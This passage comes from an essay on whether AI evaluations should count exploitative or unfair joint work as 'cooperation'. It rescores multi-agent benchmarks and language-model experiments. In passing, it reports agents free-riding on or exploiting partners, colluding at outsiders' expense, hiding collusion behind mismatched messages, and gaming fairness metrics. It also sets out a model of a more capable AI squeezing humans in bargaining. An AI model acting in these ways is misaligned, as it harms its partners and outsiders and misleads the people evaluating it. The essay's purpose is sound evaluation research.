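| The parties carry out a shared intention | Cooperation, if they share the intention | Cooperation, if they share an intention despite the lie |
| A common enterprise that isn't structurally detrimental to anyone | Defective cooperation | Not cooperation, if the loss is built into the arrangement |
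| A common plan explains what both do (acting together) | They act together | They act together |

Blomberg and Malmqvist hold that exploitation doesn't rule out cooperation, so on their view A's exploitation of B doesn't by itself show that either case isn't cooperation. LOSS also involves deception, which may rule out cooperation.

Exploitation doesn't prevent A and B from acting together. Salomone-Sehr imagines a vain dancer who gives her best only when she thinks she is alone on stage. Her choreographer lies to her and hides the other dancers, so she performs in a group piece without knowing it. Salomone-Sehr is inclined to say that she dances together with the others, but admits the case is marginal. LOSS is a clearer case of acting together, because B knows it is working with A and is wrong only about the terms.

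Whether they cooperated depends on when the deception began. Suppose A intends to pay B half the proceeds, and decides to keep most of them only when the money arrives. The payoffs are still 55 and 5. But the agency condition concerns what participants do as part of the activity, and A did nothing to undermine B's agency during the work. It seems natural to say they cooperated on the job and A then cheated B. If A planned this from the start, A got B to work by lying, and the condition fails.

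The condition also isn't met if A tries to deceive B and fails. Suppose B sees through the lie, says nothing and bargains until they agree on EVEN. Both net 30, and nobody has undermined B's agency, but Salomone-Sehr would have to deny that they cooperated, because A tried to undermine it. This is harder to accept than his verdict on LOSS. It may be better to say that A started out uncooperatively and that the two cooperated once they had agreed on terms.

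### Facts, words and purposes

Two people can agree on every payoff, message and intention in LOPSIDED and still disagree about whether A and B cooperated. Some disputes depend on facts, such as whether A lied or what would have happened if B had refused. But Salomone-Sehr accepts that disagreements about whether an offer was exploitative or coercive can be partly moral. On his account, a moral disagreement about A's terms can therefore become a disagreement about whether A and B cooperated.

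Part of the dispute is about how to use the word "cooperation". Salomone-Sehr relies on intuitions about what we would call cooperation, while Blomberg and Malmqvist find one of the results implausible. A survey could ask people whether the migrant worker cooperates with her employer, and whether their answer changes if he raises her pay. If many people say she cooperates and many say she doesn't, there may be no single everyday notion of cooperation to describe.

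Even then, which notion is more useful depends on the purpose. To explain how A and B got the job done, we need to know how they coordinated, but usually not whether the terms were fair. B may care more about whether A treated it as a partner or as a convenient source of labour, and Salomone-Sehr's notion is closer to that concern.

Whether people acted together can also matter morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a series of slights from different people is worse if they were working together, and that laws people establish together have a different status from laws that one person imposes on them. Salomone-Sehr gives the example of a wife who does most of the housework so that her husband can have a career. Describing her chores as part of a common plan, rather than as a series of individual choices, helps to show that the plan is oppressive. A social critic therefore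 needs a notion of joint activity that includes unfair cases. Salomone-Sehr uses "shared agency" for this, which leaves him free to use "cooperation" for activities that meet a higher standard.

He also gives a practical reason for not equating cooperation with acting on shared intentions. Managers may encourage employees to care about profits that will never benefit them, and he thinks that people who equate the two can't recognise this as a trick. But they can say that the employees are cooperating with managers who exploit them, so Blomberg and Malmqvist can condemn the managers as strongly as Salomone-Sehr does.

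## How scores change when exploitation is excluded

Evaluators who disagree about whether LOPSIDED is cooperation will give the same AI system different scores. Suppose a system runs 100 episodes of the joint job and reaches EVEN in 50, LOPSIDED in 30, LOSS in 10 and NONE in 10.

| What counts as cooperation | Episodes that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B do the joint job | EVEN, LOPSIDED, LOSS | 90% |
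| Both gain | EVEN, LOPSIDED | 80% |
| Each gains at least a quarter of the joint surplus (10 of the 40) | EVEN | 50% |

The system captures 90 percent of the available surplus however we score it, because every joint job creates the full 40 units.

The quarter-share rule only approximates excluding exploitation, since A may have earned its larger share. Any cut-off between 5 and 50 percent gives the same score here, because B gets 5 percent of the surplus in LOPSIDED and 50 percent in EVEN. The choice of cut-off would matter in real data, where shares vary more.

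Averaging the payoffs before applying the rule would hide the episodes that fail it. Over the 100 episodes, A gains 25.9 on average and B gains 10.1. B's average is just over a quarter of 40, so the system as a whole would pass the strictest test, although half of its episodes fail it. An evaluator therefore needs the payoffs from each episode and has to decide whether good deals can make up for bad ones.

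### A reversal of rank

The definition can also determine which of two systems scores higher. Suppose system X always reaches LOPSIDED, while system Y reaches EVEN in 70 episodes and NONE in 30.

| Measure | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| A and B do the joint job | 100% | 70% |
| Both gain | 100% | 70% |
| Each gains at least a quarter of the surplus | 0% | 70% |
| Surplus captured | 100% | 70% |
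| A's average net payoff | 48 | 24 |
| B's average net payoff | 12 | 24 |

X scores 30 points higher than Y under the first two definitions and 70 points lower under the third. Someone in B's position would prefer Y, even though Y fails at the task in almost a third of episodes.

We could give LOPSIDED partial credit instead of none. X would then rank above Y only if LOPSIDED were worth more than 0.7 times as much as EVEN. LOPSIDED is worth the same as EVEN by total payoff, but 0.19 times as much by the product of gains, so there would still be disagreement about how much credit to give.

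The strict rule also loses information. X scores 0, the same as a system that always works alone or one that always ends in LOSS. But B nets 12 with X, 10 alone and 5 in LOSS, so the three are not equally bad for B.

### Scores based on the tested agents' payoffs

None of the studies below scores the same results under competing definitions of cooperation, but some publish enough figures for readers to do part of the rescoring.

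Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments from 2021, is an early example of a benchmark whose score can favour exploitation. It places the tested agents among others whose behaviour is already fixed, and the score counts only the tested agents' average return. A tested agent that joins a population of helpful agents can therefore score well by free-riding on them.

In the joint job, a tested agent in A's role would score 55 for LOSS, 48 for LOPSIDED, 30 for EVEN and 10 for NONE, so harmful exploitation would rank first. In B's role, it would score highest for EVEN and lowest for LOSS. This kind of score is a reasonable measure of how well an agent copes with unfamiliar partners, but an evaluator would also need the partners' returns to exclude exploitation.

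### Cleaning and collecting

Two of Melting Pot's games, Cleanup and Harvest, are still widely used. In Cleanup, agents earn rewards by collecting apples, but apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, as in the game by Perolat and colleagues, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and a patch stops producing once agents have picked it bare. Cleanup is closer to the joint job, because one agent can clean the river while another collects the apples.

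Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam fails half the time. They ran four kinds of training ten times each. In the first, agents learned only from their own rewards, and in the second, from the average of both agents' rewards. In the third, inequity-averse agents lost reward when one agent got more than the other. The fourth combined concern for the partner's reward with a preference for equality. Wei and colleagues called an agent a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times per episode on average, and a free rider otherwise.

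| Training | Runs with at least one cleaner | Runs with two cleaners | Total reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 10 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Average of both rewards | 10 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Inequity aversion | 9 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Own reward only | 10 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

These figures can be used to partly re-score the methods. Inequity aversion comes last if only one agent has to clean, but second if both must. It also does much better on equality than training on the average reward, which produces a higher total reward. The difference in totals is weak evidence because the inequity-averse agents' results varied a lot between runs, but the difference in equality is large. On Wei and colleagues' equality scale, a score of 0.06 means that one agent gets about 97 percent of the reward, while LOPSIDED would score 0.40.

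It is less clear whether the free rider exploited the cleaner. When Wei and colleagues trained both agents on their average reward, each apple counted equally for the cleaner whichever agent collected it. The two agents therefore received equal payoffs in training and differed only in how many apples each collected. That difference would matter more if the agents worked for different people.

A cleaner can also end up worse off than if it had done nothing. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to control ten agents in Cleanup. Collecting an apple added 1 to an agent's reward, and each use of the cleaning beam subtracted 1. The models revised their programs over three rounds, given either the average reward alone or the average reward plus measures of equality, sustainability and peace. Gallego compared the programs with three other methods: GEPA, which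 improves a model's prompt instead of the program; a hand-written collector that always heads for the nearest apple; and a Q-learner, which learns by trial and error. The table leaves out the Q-learner because its total reward was negative, which makes its equality index hard to interpret.

| Method | Total reward per step | Equality index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown all measures | 2.75 | 0.54 |
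| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown reward only | 1.79 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown all measures | 1.37 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown reward only | 1.14 | −0.47 |
| GEPA, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | −1.75 |
| Hand-written collector | 0.10 | 0.61 |

The first five methods rank in the same order on both measures. The collector moves from the bottom of the table to the top when we rank by equality, even though its agents never clean. They pick the few apples available at the start, on average at step 16 of 1,000, and then have almost nothing to collect. Like NONE in the joint job, the collector scores high on equality without any joint work.

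With ten agents, the equality index can't fall below 0.1 unless at least one agent has a negative return. GEPA and both Claude methods average less than 0.1, so each must have had at least one episode in which an agent finished below zero. An agent that stood still and avoided the other agents' penalty beams would have got 0. If cooperation requires that everyone gains, those episodes don't count as cooperation, however high the total return. Gallego attributes GEPA's result to free-riding, though a penalty beam, which subtracts 50 from its target's return, could also push an agent below zero. We can't calculate how many episodes fail this requirement without each agent's return in each episode.

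Unequal roles may also come from the program's author rather than from any agent taking advantage of the others. In each run, all ten agents used the same program, but one of the programs allowed only four of them to clean.

Gallego's results suggest that a fairer division doesn't have to reduce the total. Gemini achieved a higher total and greater equality when it was shown equality and the other measures alongside the reward, even though it was still told only to maximise reward. Gallego's explanation is that too few cleaners and too many can produce the same total. Low equality suggests too many cleaners, while low sustainability suggests too few.

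### Language models in Cleanup and Harvest

In the experiments by Wei and Gallego, agents followed trained policies or programs. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead had language models choose every move in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules, such as which pairs of tools removed which waste. Teams of five played each game on three maps, with five trials of up to 400 steps on each map. Each agent was told in its prompt that only its own apples counted towards its score. Eight models each played in teams made up of copies of the same model, and five of them also played together in a mixed team.

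Guo and colleagues calculated the *effective number of cleaners* to measure how widely a team shared the cleaning in Cleanup. This is 1 divided by the sum of the agents' squared shares of the cleaning. It is 5 when five agents clean equally and 1 when one agent does everything. For the labour in LOPSIDED, it would be 1/(0.25² + 0.75²) = 1.6 out of a possible 2.

For nearly every model, this number fell from trial to trial. In one trial, according to the agents' notes, a copy of GPT-6 Luna ate 39 apples without cleaning, while another copy cleared 49 cells of waste and ate no apples. The team did the joint work, so this counts as cooperation under the loosest definition. It doesn't count under a definition that requires everyone to gain, because the cleaner got no more than it would have if nobody had cleaned.

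Guo and colleagues distinguish free-riding from a useful division of labour by looking at how much cleaning the whole team does. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both total cleaning and returns high, which suggests specialisation. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and two other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which suggests free-riding. This is a good test of whether concentrating the work hurts the team, but it doesn't measure fairness, since a team would pass even if one agent did all the cleaning efficiently and never ate an apple.

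They also compared average returns with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The Claude team had the highest returns in both games and one of the most even distributions, so it would do well whether or not fairness was required. GPT-6 Sol's returns in Cleanup were just as even but much lower.

The mixed team is a better test of how excluding exploitation changes scores. In Cleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The models that cleaned least gained most, and Claude earned far less than it did in a team of its own copies. But the mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. It would therefore rank high by total reward, but it might rank much lower if each agent also had to get a reasonable share of the apples for its work.

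Guo and colleagues measured the cleaning and the returns, but whether the other models exploited Claude has to be inferred. Claude did badly compared with a team that shared the work, but we don't know that it did worse than its outside option, because apples might have stopped growing if it had stopped cleaning. It also knew what was happening. It wrote in one of its notes that another agent never cleaned, and concluded that its own best role was to keep clearing waste. This knowledge would matter on Ferguson's view that valid consent can remove the wrong in an unfair deal, though Claude couldn't negotiate and could only have protested by stopping.

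In Harvest, Claude did stop cooperating in the mixed team. The Claude team earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest, partly because its agents sometimes waited for apples to grow back. In the mixed team, Claude soon concluded that others were eating most of the apples it left, so it ate them too. Its return fell to about the same level as the others', which left little unequal division to exclude.

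Sustainability scores in Harvest can also mislead. *Gossip Agents* (2026) notes that agents in earlier research kept apples growing by driving competitors away. An evaluator who scored only sustainability would count this as a success and could mistake it for restraint.

Unequal returns aren't always evidence of exploitation. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) counts agents in Harvest as cooperating when they leave apples alone where few remain. In one variant, some agents get half the usual reward for an apple and others get one and a half times as much. If one agent of each kind picks ten apples and leaves alone those in areas where few remain, they earn 5 and 15. Their equality index is 0.75, although they behaved in the same way and neither took anything from the other.

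### Payoffs in social dilemmas

The benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues uses simpler games, but its main score is also each model's own payoff. They rescaled payoffs so that a player gets 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates, then averaged them over partners and games.

In the one-shot games, the models generally defected, but GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, still cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. It scored −0.13, less than it would have scored if everyone had defected, while the other models scored between 0.09 and 0.14. GPT-4o therefore ranked first by cooperation rate and last by payoff. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifts towards better-scoring models, the more cooperative ones died out.

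The results with contracts and mediators look more encouraging, but they raise a question about who benefits.

| Model | Score with a mediator | Score with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.80 |

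Contracts had the highest average score of any mechanism in the study. But a score above 1 means that a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. In all four games, no combination of moves produces a higher total than full cooperation, and contracts only move payoffs between players. One player can therefore score above 1 only if another scores below 1.

With a mediator, Claude scored about as well as the Gemini models, but with contracts it fell to fifth. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude could be "overly nice" under contracts, a problem that mostly went away when models that sometimes defected became rarer. Its contract scores varied by about 0.29 either way, so its exact rank is uncertain. Its average was well above 0, so compared with universal defection, Claude was usually in the position of B in LOPSIDED, not B in LOSS.

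The data don't establish that this was exploitation. Claude may have proposed generous terms, approved someone else's, or kept cooperating with a partner that broke the pattern. The paper includes payoffs for every pairing of models, so an evaluator could count only the pairings in which each player gets, say, at least a quarter of the possible gain. To find out why a player got less, the evaluator would also have to read the contracts and the models' reasoning.

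Even an equal division between the players may harm people outside the game. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could help agents collude against outsiders, whose losses don't appear in the players' payoffs.

### Exploiting lenient opponents

Payne and Alloui-Cros looked for exploitation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran seven tournaments with ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and language models that are now several generations old. Each tournament began with 24 players, and every pair played a match with a fixed chance of ending after each round. Strategies that earned more points per move then got more copies in the next phase.

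Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even in hostile populations, and did badly there as a result. Claude 3 Haiku, which played in only one tournament, was the most forgiving, and tried to restore cooperation even after being exploited.

The tournament rules magnify small advantages because the number of copies a strategy gets depends on the square of its relative score. A strategy that scores 20 percent more per move than another gets about 44 percent more copies per existing copy. This rule strongly rewards exploitation when the victims don't retaliate.

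Payne and Alloui-Cros use "exploit" in the technical sense, so excluding every case of it would be a mistake. Two of the classic strategies ignore what their opponent does: one plays at random, and the other alternates between cooperating and defecting. Always defecting is the best reply to both, and defecting against a random strategy doesn't seem to wrong anyone. The prompt also told the models to maximise their total score. Gemini's play is therefore evidence of what it does with that goal, and weaker evidence of how it would treat a partner without that instruction.

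Average points aren't enough to re-score these tournaments. A strategy that averages 3 points a round may have cooperated with cooperators throughout. Or it may have exploited its partners in half the rounds, for 5 points each, and been stuck in mutual defection in the other half, for 1 point each. The record of moves would show which happened.

### Dividing work and credits

In most of these games, a model can only influence how the gains are divided. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026), one model decides the division directly. Each model in the simulated environment earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits a round for upkeep. If its balance falls below zero, it shuts down. The deciding model chooses between packages that set the work and pay for both itself and another model. The other model can't refuse, and in the basic version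 it never learns about the choice.

Perrault and Wilder estimated how much each model valued its partner's credits compared with its own. Claude Fable 5.1 valued its partner's credits as much as its own for nearly all partners. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only when the prompt described the partner as its own continuation, as a "fork" of itself, or as having similar goals.

Valuing another's credits as much as one's own doesn't imply an equal division. Suppose A gives B's payoff a weight of *w* and its own a weight of 1. A then values EVEN at 30 + 30*w* and LOPSIDED at 48 + 12*w*, so it prefers LOPSIDED whenever *w* is less than 1. When *w* is 1, A has no preference between EVEN, LOPSIDED and LOSS, because all three total 60. If Fable's valuation carried over to the joint job, Fable would therefore need some further concern for equality to have a reason to choose EVEN. This is an inference from Fable's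 choices between packages, since Perrault and Wilder didn't test the joint job.

Another experiment tested how models divide burdens, which most evaluations leave out of their payoffs. The researchers first identified which tasks each model tended to choose, then offered it the chance to give up some of the work it preferred so that the other model could have more. Fable nearly always accepted. Sol accepted about half the time when its partner was its own continuation, and less often with other partners.

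The quarter-share rule would exclude this generosity along with LOPSIDED because it is based only on shares. A model that takes the worse tasks and gives its partner most of the credits produces a very unequal division, but the partner hasn't taken advantage of it. Records of who chose the terms would distinguish a gift from a bad deal that someone else imposed.

Sol was more generous when the prompt said that future partners would see its decisions, while Fable's behaviour hardly changed. Some of Sol's generosity therefore seems strategic. This motive matters if cooperation means doing more for others than self-interest requires, but it doesn't affect a score based on shares.

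The results depend heavily on wording. Sol often accepted its own shutdown if its "continuation" would receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if its "fork" would receive them, although the prompt described the two in otherwise identical terms. Perrault and Wilder warn that the choices may not predict behaviour in other settings.

### Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

Nobody in that environment had to bargain, but agents in Anthropic's staff market bargained over real belongings. Each agent ran on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In the mixed runs, Opus agents got better prices. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, this is good evidence that the stronger model caused the difference.

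People represented by Opus also closed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. Counting deals would therefore make Opus look more cooperative, even though it got better terms at the expense of the people on the other side. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, though the difference may partly reflect which items were sold. Opus's $2.68 advantage as a seller is more reliable because it compares prices for the same item.

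It isn't clear that anyone intended to take advantage. Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no significant effect on whether items sold, or on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The advantage seems to have come more from the model's ability than from its instructions. Ferguson holds that an exploiter must believe it is wronging the other party by gaining, or be culpable for not realizing this. On that view, getting a better price is not enough to show exploitation.

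To exclude deals with a very unequal division, an evaluator would need to know what each item was worth to the buyer and the seller. The same buyer and seller traded the broken bike both times, for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Suppose the bike was worth $100 to the buyer, the most the buyer's agent said it could spend.

| Bike's value to the seller | Joint surplus | Seller's share at $65 | Seller's share at $38 |
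|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $90 | 61% | 31% |
| $25 | $75 | 53% | 17% |

The sale at $38 passes the quarter-share rule if the seller valued the bike at less than about $17, so it passes at a valuation of $10 and fails at $25. Before the market opened, Claude asked participants what they wanted for their belongings and what they would pay for other people's. Those answers give a rough estimate of the valuations, but an asking price is usually higher than the lowest price a seller would accept, so using it would understate the seller's share.

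## Should evaluations use a notion that is silent on fairness?

Whether an evaluator calls a lopsided deal "cooperation" changes the headline score, what developers train towards and what readers conclude about the system, though it doesn't change the figures for what each party gained in each episode. An evaluator could count any successful joint activity as cooperation and score fairness separately, or count it only if it is fair or respects each party's agency. They could also use several notions and name the one behind each score.

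### The case for scoring fairness separately

If cooperation requires a fair division, a system that always reaches LOPSIDED gets the same 0 as one that always works alone. A developer who saw only the 0 wouldn't know what to fix. The system that works alone may be bad at finding partners or understanding their messages, while the one that reaches LOPSIDED works well with others but needs to offer better terms.

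Separate scores also limit the effects of disagreement about fairness. Two laboratories with different standards of fairness would report the same rate of joint work for a given system and differ only in the fairness score. They could also warn that a system cooperates readily but exploits partners who have no alternative.

*M3-BENCH* already separates its indicators this way. It lists efficiency (the total payoff divided by the highest possible total), how often outcomes are Pareto improvements, and inequity (the gap between payoffs relative to the scale of the rewards). The table applies these indicators to the joint job, using 60 as the scale of the rewards.

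| Case | Efficiency | Pareto improvement on working alone? | Inequity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| LOPSIDED | 1 | Yes | 0.60 |
| LOSS | 1 | No | 0.83 |
| NONE | 0.33 | No | 0 |

No two cases have the same three scores, so the evaluator can tell them all apart without deciding which ones count as cooperation. The payoffs may still not show who did the work, so Wei and colleagues also score labour. Their measures include the total labour that agents put into the public good and how evenly they share that labour, from 0 if one agent does everything to 1 if all do the same amount. The labour in LOPSIDED would score 0.5 for evenness.

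The Cooperative AI Foundation takes the separation further in its list of agent properties, which includes deception, coerciveness and exploitability. The foundation does not say whether each property is desirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where people deploy it. It acknowledges that researchers who take this approach might neglect or misdefine an important property and have to redo their analysis.

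### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Researchers who study collusion already separate whether agents cooperate from whether their cooperation is good. Dafoe and colleagues list price fixing by firms and answer sharing by students in an exam among the kinds of "cooperation" that productive societies forbid. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, a definition that would be close to a contradiction if cooperation had to be good.

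Suppose A and B are the only sellers of a service, and they agree to raise their prices. They divide the proceeds as in EVEN, so each gains 20, and neither lies to or pressures the other. Their customer C pays 50 more. A and B meet both of Salomone-Sehr's conditions for cooperation, because his agency condition covers only the participants. An evaluator who builds fairness between partners into the definition still needs a separate measure of harm to outsiders, such as the victims of the collusion that Tewolde and colleagues warn about.

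That harm depends on the market as well as on how the agents treat each other. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) includes a rubric for classifying messages between AI agents that compete as sellers. Under this rubric, proposing to pool orders from a supplier is neutral cooperation, while asking another agent to change its retail prices is collusion. Pooling orders is harmless here because the suppliers serve thousands of customers and the agents are too small to affect them. The same proposal between two giant buyers could be an attempt to form a cartel.

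Under the rubric, an agent gets credit for refusing to collude only if it recognises that a proposal is anti-competitive and turns it down for that reason.

*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion among language-model agents, found that no single signal is enough to identify it. Agents' conversations sometimes didn't match their actions, so the framework distinguishes direct, hidden and attempted collusion. Anyone excluding collusion from a cooperation rate would have to decide which of these to exclude.

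A defender of an evaluative notion can reply that price-fixers treat each other decently and harm only outsiders. Exploitation is a fault in the relationship between the partners, so a definition could exclude exploitation but include collusion. This position is consistent, but it would still give price-fixers a high score. That weakens one of the main reasons for adopting an evaluative notion, which is that people take "cooperative" as praise.

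### The case for building fairness in

Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, describe how people read too much into such a score. Observers first mistake coordination for cooperation, then mistake cooperation for moral alignment. For example, robots harvesting a field may seem to cooperate when they are only following fixed paths that keep them from colliding. Researchers often call agents cooperative because they maximise a shared payoff, and seldom ask whether the outcome is morally good. Nandi and Eliott think such systems can seem trustworthy because the label "carries inherent normative weight".

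Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test how often people make these mistakes. They cite experiments by Langer and colleagues on whether the terms used for algorithmic decision-making systems affect how people perceive and evaluate them, and conclude that wording can significantly bias those judgements. A similar experiment on cooperation would be easy to run. Researchers could show people the results of the joint job, with the same figure labelled either "cooperation rate" or "joint completion rate", and ask how fairly they expect the system to treat a partner.

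If people take "cooperative" as praise, an evaluator could reserve the label for systems that deserve the praise, or use a plainer label and explain what it leaves out. Nandi and Eliott's diagnosis supports either option, and they deliberately don't choose a definition. They ask whether anyone can evaluate cooperation without moral projection, but leave the question open.

Training gives a stronger reason to include fairness. Suppose A can divide the 60 however it likes, and B accepts anything above 10. If A is trained only on its own payoff, it will keep almost 50. If its developer adds a bonus for completing the joint job, and the bonus is the same for every division, A will still keep almost 50. The developer may also have commercial reasons to reward a higher payoff. A training target that ignores the division doesn't create the incentive to take more, but it does nothing to counter it.

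If A gets the bonus only when each party gains at least a quarter of the joint surplus, A's best qualifying division gives it 40 and B 20. A bonus of 12 makes this worth 52 to A, more than it could get by taking nearly everything. The rule improves B's payoff, but A has no reason to go beyond the cut-off to EVEN. The developer could avoid the cut-off by rewarding the product of gains or the smallest gain, but would then have to defend that choice as a standard of fairness.

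The developer need not call this target "cooperation". A reward can combine joint work and fairness even if the evaluation reports them separately. So the argument from training shows that how gains are divided should affect the reward, but not that it belongs in the definition of cooperation.

Another difficulty with requiring respect for agency is that, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, successful cooperation often depends on coercion, such as punishing people who don't contribute. An agent that threatens to stop working with free riders may keep a group together. An evaluator who excluded every threat would give that group a low score, and excluding only wrongful threats would require a standard for identifying them.

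### Using several notions

The participant in the online discussion who defined cooperation as playing Pareto-better equilibria compared the concept to the size of a set. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers if we match each whole number with its double, but fewer if we call a set smaller whenever it is only part of another. Both ways of comparing sets are precise and useful, and mathematicians don't need to decide which one captures what "larger" really means.

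"Cooperation" may be harder to define than "larger", because people have gradually extended the word from one situation to others that resembled it. If so, a short definition that works in the prisoner's dilemma may fail in a negotiation. Evaluators can still choose a precise notion for each setting, as long as they check that it fits before using it elsewhere. Scholars of international relations similarly distinguish between "minimal" cooperation, in which states coordinate their policies tacitly, "thin" cooperation, in which they do so explicitly, and "thick" cooperation, in which they act jointly.

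This would make papers easier to compare, but developers could choose whichever notion makes their system look best. The developer of system X, for example, could advertise its score of 100 percent for completed jobs and omit its 0 under the quarter-share rule. To prevent this, evaluators could choose the main notion before running the test and publish the scores under the others too. They should also give the score a name that says what it measures, such as "joint completion rate", because people who quote a "cooperation rate (non-evaluative)" may drop the word in brackets.

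### Whether a neutral baseline exists

A non-evaluative notion would lose much of its appeal if stating it required a judgement about fairness. We can count completed joint jobs without any baseline, but that count includes LOSS. To exclude LOSS because B didn't gain, we need a baseline that specifies what B would otherwise have had.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows why this matters when one party is much stronger. It distinguishes the *no-interaction baseline*, what each party would have without the other, from the *disagreement point*, what each would have if bargaining failed. The disagreement point can be worse for the weaker party, because the stronger one may be able to harm it if it refuses the terms.

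In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Before AI, humans had all of it, which gave them a payoff of 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. With AI, a share *x* gives them a payoff of 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how much more productive the resources have become. If *s* is 4, humans need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before.

Now suppose that:

- the AI doesn't care about humans, and would be half as productive without them;
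- it needs to leave them at least a tenth of the resources to keep them contributing;
- humans would lose half of their former payoff if bargaining failed, which would leave them with 0.32;
- the AI has nearly all the bargaining power.

The AI then offers humans little more than a tenth, which gives them a payoff of about 0.33. They accept because this is better than 0.32, but it is only about half of what they had before AI. The AI produces about 90 percent of its maximum output, compared with 50 percent without humans. A share of 0.4 would have given humans 0.80 and left the AI with 60 percent, so both would have been better off than if they had never met.

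With the same value of *s*, if the AI could produce more than three quarters of its maximum output without humans, no division would leave both better off than they would be apart, unless the AI cared about the humans. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AI will depend less on humans as it grows more capable. But the distinction between the two baselines doesn't depend on that assumption.

It also applies to the joint job. Suppose A can sabotage B's solo work, so B would net 3 if it refused A's terms. A openly offers terms that leave A with 55 and B with 5, as in LOSS. B gains 2 compared with refusing but loses 5 compared with never having met A. An evaluator who uses the disagreement point as the baseline records a mutual gain, while one who uses the no-interaction baseline records a loss for B.

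The no-interaction baseline is better for detecting harm because A can't lower it by making threats. But if A stole B's tools before the test began, we have to decide whether "no interaction" means B without A but still missing its tools, or B with its tools back. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) calls boundaries a key concept missing from utility theory. The stolen tools illustrate one such gap, since we can't tell from the payoffs what originally belonged to B.

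A notion based on mutual gain can therefore depend on a judgement about the baseline, even if it requires no particular division of the gains. But evaluators can state the baseline, and readers who prefer another can recalculate the gains. Mohseni, for example, tests whether humans end up better off than before AI, without claiming that this is the right standard, and notes that some outcomes would be judged differently under a standard of fair division. A notion that requires fairness also needs a baseline, as well as a rule for dividing the gains.

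### Whether people use the fairness score

Scoring fairness separately does little good if nobody looks at the scores. Multi-agent researchers often report them. *Fairness over Equality*, for example, gives results for each type of agent, which shows whether agents with lower rewards per apple also get knocked out of the game more often. But Cobben and colleagues found that their fairness measures usually agreed with the total, so they left them out of their main results.

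Buyers who compare models on public leaderboards may never see a cooperation score, let alone a fairness score beside it. Tewolde and colleagues looked through hundreds of benchmarks that three leaderboards tracked in April 2026 and identified only two on multi-agent systems.

Even when researchers do report fairness, the score may add little. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that in symmetric two-player games, inequality follows exactly from how much more often one player exploits the other. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gap between the players' average payoffs is

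5 × |share of rounds in which only A defects − share in which only B defects|

When the researchers plotted fairness against total payoff, they got a V shape, because fairness was high both among pairs that mostly defected and among pairs that mostly cooperated. A fairness score is more informative in games like Cleanup, where agents can divide the labour in many ways.

Researchers also train agents on fairness, as Wei and colleagues did in Cleanup. The fairness-based training in *Fairness over Equality* improved returns and sustainability by closing the gap in how often different types of agents were knocked out. However, according to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), Gallego identified two ways to game such metrics without improving anyone's welfare: manipulating the environment's state or bypassing its dynamics.

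So researchers can optimise a separate fairness score, but they can't assume that a higher score means better treatment. The same problem would affect a definition of cooperation that included the score. None of these studies shows whether companies train commercial agents on fairness, so it is still reasonable to worry that developers will ignore a separate score.

### Research, training and release

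A notion of cooperation that leaves out fairness suits research best, because it lets researchers test how fairness affects cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues found that students cooperated about half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. If unfair interactions couldn't count as cooperation, part of this finding would be true by definition, and the researchers would need another word for the behaviour they measured.

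In training, what developers reward matters more than what they call cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues caution against relying on fair-minded agents alone, because prompts and training for moral behaviour work only if users and developers choose to apply them. Their mechanisms avoid this problem but can also sustain very unequal deals, so a developer who wants fair deals has to reward them or design the rules to require them.

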